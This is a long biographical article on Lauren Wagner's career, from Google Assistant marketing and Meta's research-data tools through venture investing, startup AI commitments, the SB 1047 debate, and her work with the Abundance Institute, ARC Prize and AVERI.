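# Lauren Wagner's career: Google, Meta, venture investing and AI policy

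## Education, first jobs, Google and Meta (to 2022)

Lauren Wagner is an American technology worker, investor and policy adviser who held product jobs at Google and Meta before moving into venture capital and AI policy. According to short profiles from the Foresight Institute and Lawfare, both titled *Lauren Wagner*, she is a nonresident fellow at the Abundance Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with emerging technology.

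Most public information about Wagner's career comes from profiles like these, on the websites of organizations that hosted her, published her or took her on. She probably supplied the text of most of them, so two profiles that agree only weakly confirm a claim. Each shows only how she or her host described her work at the time. Company announcements, newspaper reports and scientific papers are stronger evidence when they address a claim.

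### Education and first jobs

Wagner's fullest profile, the International Center for Law & Economics' page as of August 2026, lists a bachelor's degree and a master's in health administration from Cornell University, and a master's in the social science of the internet from the University of Oxford. Her Berggruen Institute profile, from her 2022–2023 fellowship there, and her undated Tech Policy Press contributor page list the same universities and add that the first degree was a Bachelor of Science. None of the three gives a year for any degree or a subject for the bachelor's.

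Wagner began her career as a research scientist at the US National Institutes of Health, according to the center. She then worked in product marketing and strategy at Truveris and Telefónica. Product marketing, which technology companies also call go-to-market work, means deciding who a product is for, how to present it and how to attract users or developers.

Truveris sells data analysis to those who pay for prescription drugs. According to HIT Consultant (2017), it gathers data from across the pharmacy trade and uses it to find savings for employers, unions, government bodies, drug makers, retail pharmacies and consumers. One of its products, TruBid, helps clients understand and shop for contracts with pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run the drug portion of a health plan. Telefónica is a Spanish telecommunications group with networks in Europe and Latin America.

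The center does not date these jobs or make clear which of the two companies came first. Truveris started in 2009, so Wagner cannot have joined it before then. The other profiles are consistent with the list but do not name the employers. Tech Policy Press mentions digital health among her fields, and the Berggruen Institute refers to startups and multinationals.

### Google Assistant

At Google, Wagner was product marketing lead for Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. The center credits her with helping to grow the Assistant's worldwide "developer ecosystem", the outside companies and programmers who build on a product. A voice assistant's maker programs it to set timers and report the weather, but a coffee chain or airline usually has to build the function for ordering a coffee or checking a booking. Google ran a platform for this, Actions on Google, and Amazon had a rival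 one for its assistant, Alexa.

Google started well behind Amazon, which in October 2017 had more than 25,000 voice applications, over thirty times as many as Google, according to *New Google Assistant Developer Incentives and Tools Announced* (2017), an article on the trade site Voicebot. That ratio implies that Google had roughly 800 or fewer. The article lists what Google did to catch up. It published templates that let people who could not program make a trivia game or personality quiz by filling in a spreadsheet. It let outside applications take payments through the assistant, which Amazon did not yet allow, and it opened a category for children's applications. Developers could also earn T-shirts, a Google Home speaker and up to $200 a month in Google cloud computing credit, which covered much or all of the cost of running a small application.

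Google product manager Brad Abrams (2018) wrote in *Actions on Google at I/O* that by May 2018 the assistant was on more than 500 million devices and could perform over a million Actions. The Actions total includes those Google built itself, so it is not comparable with the earlier count of outside applications. Participating companies included Starbucks, Disney and Singapore Airlines.

Google ended its Assistant Developer Community Program after two years, saying it wanted to plan new ways of working with developers. In June 2022, after changing its plans for outside voice applications, it sent developers parting gifts of cloud credit and Google Store vouchers. Some got $400 in credit and $1,200 in vouchers, while others got as little as $50 in credit, according to *Google Offers Action Developers Cloud Credit 'Severance Package' (Updated)* (2022), also on Voicebot. These announcements and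 reports show what courting developers involved at Google, but they do not mention Wagner, and it is unknown which of the measures she worked on.

Her years at Google are also uncertain. The Berggruen Institute's profile mentions "10 years" before Meta, which most likely covers Google, Truveris and Telefónica together rather than Google alone, because the same sentence also includes startups and multinationals. Incubator List's *Lauren Wagner*, an entry in a directory of investors, instead describes a decade at Google and Meta leading trust and safety work. This looks like a garbled copy of the same claim, and it omits her marketing job at Google Assistant.

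Tech Policy Press also says in its profile of Wagner that she has spent fifteen years building products that use privacy-sensitive data. The profile mentions work she did in November 2023, so the fifteen years would have begun around 2008. If ten of them came before Meta, she joined Meta in the late 2010s, though this is only an estimate from round numbers.

### Meta and its research-data team

Wagner joined Facebook before the company was renamed Meta in October 2021. She worked in trust and safety, the field concerned with limiting abuse, fraud, misinformation and other harm on online services. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, she led product strategy for transparency tools and for efforts against misinformation on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Berggruen Institute adds that she was responsible for "market adoption", meaning getting the intended users to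 start using the tools.

The institute also credits her with developing tools for fact-checking and crowdsourced content moderation, though the profile names no specific tools. In Facebook's fact-checking program, outside organizations judged whether posts were accurate. Crowdsourced moderation has ordinary users do part of that work. Just Security's *Lauren Wagner* describes her work at both Google and Meta as "policy and go-to-market initiatives". The Berggruen and Tech Policy Press profiles do not mention policy work at either company, and the word "policy" may partly reflect her later career.

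The transparency work is much better documented because Facebook published a lot about it. The background was the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users without proper consent. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the resulting privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission, and it became far more restrictive toward outsiders, including academics. The Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT) team gave academics controlled access to the platform's data.

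Much of what FORT released was in the form of an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data or functions from a company's systems. Anyone can read a public Facebook page by eye, but a researcher's program can use an API to collect the activity of thousands of pages. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Kiran Jagadeesh, a Meta product manager, made the same distinction.

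FORT's first API, the Pages API, came out in 2020 and covered Facebook Pages, the public profiles of businesses, organizations and well-known people. *New Analytics API for researchers studying Facebook Page data* (Lohman and Jagadeesh, 2021) gives that date and announces the API's successor, released on March 24, 2021. The new API gave academics daily totals for every public Page, so that they could follow trends over time and choose which Pages to study closely. The totals were approximate, and Facebook warned that they did not reflect deleted posts or withdrawn likes. It also said that the US Centers for Disease Control's page seemed to have lost a few hundred followers in one month, probably because users had closed their accounts.

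Researchers got access to the Analytics API through Social Science One, which Harvard and Stanford professors had set up in 2018 to broker data sharing between Facebook and academics. Its grantees had access by default, and others had to apply. Researchers worked inside FORT's computing environment, using common programming languages. They could publish without Facebook's permission, but Facebook could read a draft first and remove confidential or personal information.

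Facebook presented the next tool, the Researcher API, on June 3, 2021 at F8, its developer conference. AdExchanger's *Facebook Homes In On Messaging At Its F8 Developers Conference* listed it among upcoming products, and by early December about two dozen invited institutions had access. The API covered much more than Pages. *Introducing the Researcher Platform*, by FORT staff (Li, Pyke and colleagues, 2022), describes billions of data points, some historical and some nearly real-time, from public Pages, groups, events and posts in the United States and the European Union.

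Those data included information about users, so academics could access the data only on the Researcher Platform, which Li and colleagues announced on January 11, 2022. Approved researchers logged in over a private network and did their analysis there, with free computing power. The system kept researchers from seeing one another's work and recorded their activity. Academics could also use it to check some of Meta's transparency reports against the underlying data. The platform's engineers had already presented its design at a computing conference in July 2021.

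Many academics disliked the terms. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of Princeton University applied in March 2021 for data on election advertising, then withdrew over a contract that let Facebook review drafts for "confidential information", a term the company did not define when asked. *Investigating Facebook* (Murgia, Criddle and Murphy, 2021), a *Financial Times* report, describes his case and a Social Science One data set that left out around half of Facebook's US users and spoiled months of work. Facebook also clashed with researchers at New York University over Ad Observer, a browser extension they used to collect the political ads that volunteers saw. Facebook ordered them to stop in October 2020 and shut down their accounts in August 2021, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. In Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021), Facebook said the extension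 took data from users who had never agreed to it. Meta told the *Financial Times* that it had worked to correct the faulty data set, that users of the new Researcher API would not have to sign the disputed contract, and that it reviewed drafts only where research involved sensitive user data and never asked academics to change their findings.

### The 2020 election study

The largest project FORT supported was a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes and behavior during the 2020 US election. Two professors, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, chose fifteen other academics to work with Meta's researchers. Meta could not veto their choices, according to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's papers. The academics began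 meeting in March 2020 and agreed with Meta's researchers on four subjects: misinformation and political knowledge, polarization, participation, and attitudes toward democratic institutions.

Facebook (2020) announced the study at the end of August and expected between 200,000 and 400,000 US adults to join. All had to give explicit consent before anyone analyzed their individual data. Some would answer surveys. For others, Facebook would show more or fewer posts or ads of a given kind, or ask them to stay off the service for a time. A smaller group would install an app that recorded what other media they used. NORC at the University of Chicago ran the surveys, and data collection continued until February 2021. The Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) noted in *Facebook enlists researchers to study its impact on 2020 election* that participants were paid but the academics were not.

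For example, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of each group for the six weeks before the vote and detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

The design included several protections against interference by Meta. The teams registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. A few academics on each paper had final say over the text, and Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal duties. Pan and colleagues report one such request, for clearer wording about how Meta disables and deletes accounts. Other scholars can apply to a University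 of Michigan archive for the data. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a 2023 paper from the project, describes the access controls in its data statement.

Meta nevertheless paid for the research, held the raw data and wrote the code that turned them into tables, which the academics then checked. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who is not related to Lauren Wagner, was the project's independent observer. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the study did not meet his standard for independent funding, and that Meta had not let the academics pursue ideas that would have required new engineering on Facebook.

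### Wagner's part in the work

The Berggruen Institute's profile makes the strongest claim about Lauren Wagner's time at Meta, crediting her with developing the first APIs and data sets for academics, including the election study. Facebook's pages and the press name other people in the leading roles. Kurt Wagner named Chaya Nayak as the head of FORT in 2020, and Facebook (2021) gave Nayak the same title in its listing for the F8 session on the Researcher API. Jagadeesh co-wrote the announcements of the Analytics API and the Researcher Platform. All Global News' *Facebook Academic Research API*, which rewords a TechCrunch interview, names Jagadeesh as the product manager who led the Researcher API.

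Allcott and colleagues thank more than forty people for supporting the election study, grouped by function, from project management and engineering to legal review and content design. Wagner is not on the list, but it has no group for product marketing, so she may have contributed in a role the acknowledgments did not cover.

The Pages API was the first in FORT's own series, and the claim that it was "first" holds at most for that series. Social Science One was already offering data before July 2020, when Facebook opened a single hub for researchers. The hub included FORT, CrowdTangle (a tool for following public posts), an archive of advertisements and a program of data for humanitarian use, according to Facebook's *CrowdTangle opens public application for academics* (2020).

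The International Center for Law & Economics describes Wagner's role more modestly, saying that she led product strategy for transparency tools, which fits the evidence better. Someone in that job would have helped decide which academics the tools should serve and how to bring them in, while Nayak ran the team and its engineers built the systems. But even this description comes from a profile that Wagner probably supplied. By the time of her Berggruen fellowship in 2022–2023, she had left Meta and was a principal at Link Ventures, a venture capital firm.

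## Venture investing, startup AI standards and the SB 1047 debate, 2022 to 2024

### Link Ventures and the Berggruen fellowship

After Meta, Wagner was a principal at Link Ventures, a venture capital firm near MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Such firms buy stakes in young companies and depend on a few large successes, since most of the companies disappoint. A principal usually finds and assesses companies to invest in and ranks below the partners.

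*Link Ventures*, an entry on MIT Orbit's job board, describes the firm as an investor in early-stage companies that use data science, machine learning and AI. The firm's own website now describes it more narrowly, as a backer of AI companies with technical founders, especially from MIT and Harvard. It supports them up to Series A, often a startup's first large round of investment, and offers them office space, computing power and help with payroll and legal work. Founders of Liquid AI, Mercor and Blitzy endorse the firm on the site. The site is dated 2025, so it may not match the firm as Wagner knew it.

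Descriptions of her job changed in a similar way. During her fellowship, the Berggruen Institute wrote that she invested in early-stage technology startups. The International Center for Law & Economics wrote in its 2026 profile that she focused on early-stage AI startups. Both can be true of a firm that already favored machine learning. Neither profile names a company she invested in.

The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, made Wagner a fellow for 2022–2023. Her subject was the trust and safety industry, the field she had worked in at Meta. The institute said she would try to broaden discussion of how to reduce online harm and to train young technologists to consider how their work affects society as well as individuals. A Tech Policy Press profile that mentions her work from November 2023 still calls her a current fellow, so she may have stayed longer than planned.

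On August 7, 2023, Singularity, a company that teaches courses on new technology, released a podcast interview with Wagner about trust and safety. The episode runs for 42 minutes, according to the directory Radio and Podcast. In the episode description, Singularity introduced her as an investor and researcher and said the interview would cover what she had learned at Cornell, Oxford, Meta and Google, and how it had shaped her approach to policy. Other topics included free speech, political polarization and government regulation. By then she was helping to write AI guidelines for startups.

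### The Responsible Innovation Labs working group

Wagner's first known AI policy work was for Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit of technology founders and investors. Hemant Taneja, who ran the venture firm General Catalyst, founded it with two former executives of the payments company Stripe, as Confino reported in the Fortune article *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (2023). RIL first attracted attention for its work around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023).

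That year Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) brought together a coalition to write AI guidelines for startups and the investors who fund them. According to its *Overview* from that summer, RIL did this because many groups were working on AI standards, but none had focused enough on startups or won them over. A core working group of twenty people met weekly through the summer. Its members included Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer; Chloé Bakalar, Meta's chief ethicist; Liane Lovitt, a policy analyst at the AI company Anthropic; and Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's college of computing. Taneja and two colleagues from General Catalyst also took part. RIL said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the text.

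RIL listed Wagner in the group as an adviser to the nonprofit and a Berggruen fellow. It did not mention Link Ventures. She may already have left the firm, but other members also gave only some of their affiliations. By October her title was senior adviser. The overview does not record who wrote which part of the guidelines.

The final text had five commitments, whose titles Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, an issue of an AI newsletter, reproduces:

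1. Secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI.
2. Foster trust through transparency.
3. Forecast AI risks and benefits.
4. Audit and test to ensure product safety.
5. Make regular and ongoing improvements.

Under the first commitment, a company would set up internal procedures for governing its use of AI, reduce risks, protect privacy and prioritize security, according to Axios. Investors would consider the commitments during due diligence before investing, and would encourage companies they had already invested in to do the same. They could rarely do more than encourage, because a single venture firm does not usually control the companies it funds.

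RIL published a longer protocol alongside the commitments to explain how to carry them out, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* notes. The protocol included advice on organizing a responsible AI team, running safety tests and consulting people outside the company, according to *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), a Bloomberg story in InvestmentNews.

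### The Commerce Department and the Fortune interview

Early reports differ on how closely the US Commerce Department was involved. Confino called the plan a joint effort and wrote that the government would make a voluntary agreement with venture firms. A senior department official described a more limited role to Axios, saying the department had told RIL about its priorities. The official also called voluntary commitments "critical first steps that can serve as a bridge to regulation."

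The official's account is probably more accurate. A later Axios article, *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023), carries a correction that the department worked with RIL on the guidelines but was not part of it. RIL listed the department as a source of feedback, along with academics, civil society groups and private-sector experts. Still, the department publicly supported the project, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appeared at the launch.

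Confino's article, published on October 3, 2023, is the best independent evidence of Wagner's role. It quotes her as RIL's senior adviser, alongside its executive director, Gaurab Bansal. Wagner said the project was aimed at startups because large companies had responsible AI and trust and safety teams, often staffed by people with doctorates, and "early-stage companies don't have that." She and Bansal also argued that investors and customers would avoid a startup that could not promise to use AI responsibly.

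### The launch and its critics

RIL launched the commitments in San Francisco on November 14, 2023. Raimondo said the biggest AI companies could not be the only ones to make such promises, according to GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. The White House had already gotten voluntary commitments from large developers, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. After brief public remarks, Raimondo joined investors and startup leaders for a closed discussion.

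Axios reported that 35 investors had signed by the launch. The Bloomberg story also counted 35 firms, including General Catalyst, Felicis Ventures, Insight Partners and Lux Capital. The Chronicle gave the same number for companies and investor groups combined. PYMNTS (2023), a payments news site, reported more than 40 venture firms in an article on the reaction to the launch. Taneja counted more than 35 venture firms and more than 15 other companies, or at least 50 signatories in all.

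According to the Tech Policy Press profile, Wagner "launched the first AI governance framework for 100+ startups and venture capitalists" at RIL. That figure is about twice Taneja's minimum and nearly three times the number in most launch reports. More signatories may have joined later, or the phrase could refer to the startups and investors the framework was meant for, since Axios expected the guidelines to cover thousands of companies through their investors.

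The profile also gives Wagner more personal credit than the news reports do, which present Taneja and Bansal as the leaders. RIL's own list places her among twenty members of the working group. Bansal made a more careful version of the profile's "first" claim, telling Axios that RIL thought these were the first industry-led commitments built for startups and their backers.

Investors and founders often reacted with hostility. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted an announcement of the framework on X with the words "Absolutely not." Others on the site treated the signatories as a list of investors to avoid, and some people in AI canceled meetings with venture firms, according to PYMNTS. They said such public statements endangered open-source AI research and helped large companies shape regulation in their favor. Many critics doubted that venture investors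 had the skills to audit an AI model.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.AI, objected to the fourth commitment. He argued that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, which users can put to almost any task, and that trying to do so would probably make it less safe. RIL's summer overview had called the same part of the protocol "Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness", which was much less open to this objection than the published title because it referred to evidence rather than a guarantee.

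Taneja replied on November 15. He stressed the value of open-source AI, warned against bad or excessive regulation, and distinguished a company's internal rules from rules imposed by government. He also promised that government would hear from founders at every stage, not only from companies with large budgets and offices in Washington. The commitments had no formal means of enforcement, but Bansal told Bloomberg he expected founders and investors to hold one another to them. There is no record of Wagner answering the critics herself.

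### AI policy work in 2024

Wagner says that in 2024 she worked on AI governance and benchmarking with MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI. It is best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and it was also building chatbot safety tests that year. The Tech Policy Press, Just Security and International Center for Law & Economics profiles do not list MLCommons among her posts, so this was probably a smaller commitment than her work for RIL.

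Her other policy work that year concerned SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) similarly defines them as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. In an analysis of SB 1047, the committee wrote that the bill would apply to models that took at least $100 million in computing power to train.

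SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and the California legislature passed an amended version in late August. The bill would have required developers of the AI models it covered to publish and follow written safety plans and to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophes, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) explains that developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down and an outside audit every year.

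Wagner also says she took part in a working group on the bill at Context Fund. Context Fund says its mission is to provide personal AI for scientists and investors. It awards grants of $1,000 or more for open-source AI products. It also lists MLCommons among its "friends", which may be how Wagner's two projects were connected.

The result was probably Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, which opposed the bill and suggested research grants and narrower laws instead. It later grew into a collection of statements from opponents, including members of Congress, academics and investors. The fund published a second paper, *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, after legislators amended the bill in July. Neither paper lists its authors, so Wagner's contribution is unclear. In its article *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the online education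 company DeepLearning.AI referred readers to the first paper for more detail.

Startups and their investors were becoming more active in Washington at the same time. In May 2024, Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their DC game* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were visiting lawmakers more often. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, planned to meet members of Congress and speak at the Economic Club. His firm wanted policies that promoted open-source AI and made large companies' products work with those of smaller rivals.

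Politico also reported on startup lobbying in Washington that year. Just Security says Politico, the New York Times, Fortune, Axios and CNBC have featured Wagner, but does not cite individual articles. The Fortune feature was the 2023 interview. Axios' September and November 2023 reports on RIL do not quote her.

### The veto letter and the Carnegie debate

In September 2024 Wagner signed an open letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047. Signatory 27 is listed as "Lauren Wagner, Advisor, Radium Ventures". This is almost certainly her, because the International Center for Law & Economics credits her with founding a business called Radium. People signed through an online form, so she probably wrote the description herself.

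The page's last update is dated September 16, 2023, but the year must be a mistake for 2024, since the bill did not exist in 2023. It had 228 entries by then, although a few people appear twice. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first signatory. Others included Mike Knoop, who listed ARC Prize among his affiliations, and five people from the Abundance Institute. Wagner later worked with both organizations.

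On September 12 she spoke in an online debate about the bill hosted by Carnegie California, the West Coast office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. According to the event announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), the motion was that the bill would do more good than harm if enacted as it then stood. Two speakers argued for the motion and two against in the hour-long debate.

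The announcement does not list the speakers by side, but Wagner and Stoica had both signed the veto letter, so they must have been the two opponents. Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, must then have argued for the bill. Hendrycks and Stoica were AI researchers, and Ramakrishnan taught tort law. Wagner was the only one of the four with a background in product work and investing.

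Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Kohler and Klaus, he said he supported its safety goals but wanted a different approach, and he later convened experts to draft a policy framework for frontier models.

### Other posts in 2024

For the debate, Carnegie introduced Wagner as a researcher and investor who advised the Data & Trust Alliance and was a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations.

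The Data & Trust Alliance is a coalition of large organizations that develops shared practices for using data and AI. It has 29 members, including IBM, Mastercard, Nike and Walmart, according to *Saira Jesani*, SYPartners' profile of its executive director. Its members have produced tools for checking the safety of algorithms, a guide to assessing AI when one company buys another, and standards for recording where data comes from. The work resembles Wagner's at RIL, but for much larger companies. In 2023, RIL had named the alliance as one of the groups interested in contributing to its protocol, so she may have met the alliance's staff through RIL. Just Security calls her a "strategic partner" to the alliance rather than an adviser, and neither title suggests that she was an employee.

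The Council on Foreign Relations is a US think tank and membership organization for people who work on or follow foreign policy. Its term members are younger professionals who join for a fixed number of years. Wagner was still a term member in 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

Sources differ on what Radium is and on Wagner's role there. The veto letter lists her as an adviser to "Radium Ventures", a name that suggests an investment firm. The center calls it Radium, "a studio focused on accelerating trustworthy AI adoption", and says she founded it. A studio in this sense usually helps to build or advise companies and does not necessarily invest in them. Radium may have changed its name and purpose after 2024, or "adviser" may have described what Wagner did for clients of a business she already owned. Just Security's profile describes her as an investor and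 adviser who backs early-stage AI startups in regulated industries, which fits either explanation, but it does not mention Radium.

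## The Abundance Institute and other posts, 2025 and 2026

By July 2025 Wagner was a nonresident fellow at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. A year later she still held the fellowship and also worked at the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems. She was also making her own investments and working on a new project on the use of AI in policymaking.

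### The Abundance Institute

The Abundance Institute, in Salt Lake City, dates its founding to 2024. Its founder and chief executive, Chris Koopman, has a law degree and worked on public policy in Washington before moving to Utah in 2018 to help launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. Koopman admires the early World Wide Web, which grew quickly with little regulation, and wants the same freedom for newer technologies. The institute's team of twelve wrote articles, made videos, held events and spoke at state capitols, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*.

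That partnership began in March 2025. Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025) reported that the institute and the university planned to advise academics, policymakers and inventors on what keeps new technologies off the market, starting with AI and energy. The two subjects overlap because AI uses a lot of electricity. Koopman said getting permits for a new power plant took five to fifteen years on average, probably too slow to keep up with the growth of AI.

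Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, runs the institute's AI work as head of AI policy, a title also used in Lawfare's *Neil Chilson*. He was once chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. Like Koopman, he came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, according to *About Neil* (2025), his biography for a congressional hearing.

In March 2025 Chilson and Josh Smith, the institute's energy policy lead, sent the federal government proposals for its planned AI strategy. State legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills at the time, and *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) called for a single, "light touch" national regime instead. Chilson and Smith wanted regulators to focus on particular uses of AI rather than on models, and courts to hold the companies that deploy a model responsible for harm before those that developed it. They also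 wanted new power plants connected to the grid within a year. Wagner was not an author, and Chilson and Smith wrote in their own names, noting that their views were not necessarily the institute's.

### Wagner's fellowship

Lawfare and the Foresight Institute call Wagner a nonresident fellow, while the International Center for Law & Economics calls her just a "fellow". A nonresident fellow is affiliated with a research institute but not based there, and usually has a main job elsewhere. The Abundance Institute's list from November 2024, on what appears to be a preview copy of its website, fits this description. The twelve fellows are listed separately from the eleven staff. Seven of the fellows worked at universities, and another was editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine.

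Wagner was not on that list, so she probably became a fellow between November 2024 and July 2025. She had already sided with some of the institute's staff over SB 1047 in September 2024.

The earliest dated evidence of the fellowship is a podcast episode that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, released on July 29, 2025. *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Wagner and Freedman, 2025) was about SB 813, another California AI bill, and covered independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check AI developers' work. The guests also discussed partnerships between government and business, and the federal AI strategy on which Chilson and Smith had commented. The host, Kevin Frazier, was a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and a senior editor at Lawfare. The other guest, Andrew Freedman, was co-founder and chief strategy officer of Fathom, which later helped fund a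 nonprofit promoting AI audits.

Wagner's other known work under the institute's name is her part in a 2026 paper on those audits. She also gave a talk that year for the Foresight Institute, which introduced her as a fellow. She is not known to have written a report or article for the Abundance Institute itself.

### The ARC Prize Foundation

Wagner is head of policy and growth at the ARC Prize Foundation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The foundation lists her under "Policy & Growth" in a team of eight. It is a nonprofit that wants to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it associates with adapting to new situations and solving unfamiliar problems as efficiently as people do.

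Its ARC-AGI tests measure how well an AI system learns an unfamiliar task, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the prize, considers the ability to learn skills from a few examples the defining feature of general intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses games without instructions. A system must discover the goal for itself and loses points for wasted moves, judged against human players, according to Web Directions' *The Benchmark With No Instructions*.

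The organization began in June 2024 as a $1 million contest. More than 1,400 teams entered, but nobody won the $600,000 grand prize that year. The test became much better known in December, when OpenAI worked with the organizers to try its new o3 model on it. Until then Knoop and the test's creator, François Chollet, had paid for everything themselves. In January 2025 they announced they were turning the prize into a nonprofit foundation, with Greg Kamradt as president.

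The ARC Prize Foundation (2025) announced that it aimed to make ARC-AGI "an academic, policy, and industry standard for measuring and guiding AGI," which helps explain why such a small organization would want someone to work on policy. Neither the foundation nor the center describes Wagner's duties, but a policy job at ARC Prize would probably involve explaining to officials what the tests measure and persuading governments to use the results. "Growth" most likely means attracting more researchers, companies and donors. Both kinds of work would draw on her experience in product marketing.

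She probably took the job after January 2025, because the announcement of the new leadership doesn't mention her. Just Security calls her a "strategic partner" to ARC Prize, so she may have started as an outside adviser and joined the team later.

### The AI-Enabled Policymaking Project

Wagner is also co-founder and director of the AI-Enabled Policymaking Project. The International Center for Law & Economics lists this title first in its profile of her, before her posts at the ARC Prize Foundation and the Abundance Institute, which suggests it was her main role by August 2026.

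The center describes the project as "an R&D and product lab" for bringing AI into policymaking. Such a lab would build and test software for officials as well as write about it. The software might, for example, sort the thousands of comments an agency can receive on a proposed rule. The center does not name the project's products, other founders, partners or funders, or give its starting date.

The new project is about how policymakers can use AI, which makes it different from most of Wagner's earlier policy jobs. The work at Responsible Innovation Labs and in the SB 1047 debate dealt with how companies or governments should control AI. The Lawfare, Foresight Institute and Just Security profiles do not mention the project. It may be recent, since Foresight's profile includes a 2026 talk, but a short biography can also leave out a current job.

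### Investing and Andreessen Horowitz

According to the center, Wagner is an angel investor and a scout for Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest US venture capital firms. Angel investors put their own money into young companies, often before a venture firm would consider them. Scouts look for promising startups on a venture firm's behalf. Some only make introductions, while others invest a small budget from the firm, and they typically receive a share of any profit. They usually have other jobs and are not employees of the firm.

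The arrangement lets a venture firm hear about companies through people who have different contacts from its partners. Wagner's contacts came from Google, Meta, Link Ventures and AI policy. The center does not give the terms or start date of her arrangement, or name the companies she has backed. Just Security's profile mentions her investing but not Andreessen Horowitz.

The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a direct financial interest in AI rules, and it lobbies on those rules. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had publicly rejected the startup commitments that Wagner helped write in 2023. In April 2026 the firm published a policy paper on open-source AI, which developers can use and modify freely. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argued that open-source tools would probably become the basis for AI development by startups and researchers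 worldwide.

Andreessen Horowitz also has links to the Abundance Institute and ARC Prize. Matt Perault, who co-wrote the open-source paper, was a fellow at the Abundance Institute in November 2024, while working at the University of North Carolina. By February 2025 he was writing about AI policy for Andreessen Horowitz, and Chilson and Smith cited one of those articles in their proposals. The firm's New York office co-hosted a private event for AI researchers at the end of ARC Prize's 2024 university tour. These links don't show how Wagner became a scout, or that the firm had any part in her other appointments.

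### AVERI and the auditing paper

In January 2026 Wagner co-wrote a paper with 47 others on how independent auditors could check the leading AI companies. The paper came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI working mainly on policy. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as a think tank trying to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". He told Fortune that AVERI would not perform audits itself, and that accounting firms, testing firms or new companies could do that work.

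*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check AI companies' claims about safety and security, using confidential information as well as what the companies publish. It defines four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company. It recommends the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second for the most advanced, because the top two levels are not yet feasible.

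Wagner is 42nd in the list of authors and the only one from the Abundance Institute. According to a note in the paper, each author contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. The note does not list individual contributions, so she may have written part of the paper or only reviewed a section. According to the same note, authors other than Brundage do not necessarily agree with every claim, and the authors' employers have not endorsed the paper.

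The second point matters in Wagner's case because the paper's proposal differs from what the Abundance Institute's staff favored, though the two could coexist. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, which would add a condition for suppliers. Chilson and Smith had wanted to remove some conditions by exempting companies that sell AI to the federal government from state AI rules that interfered with their contracts.

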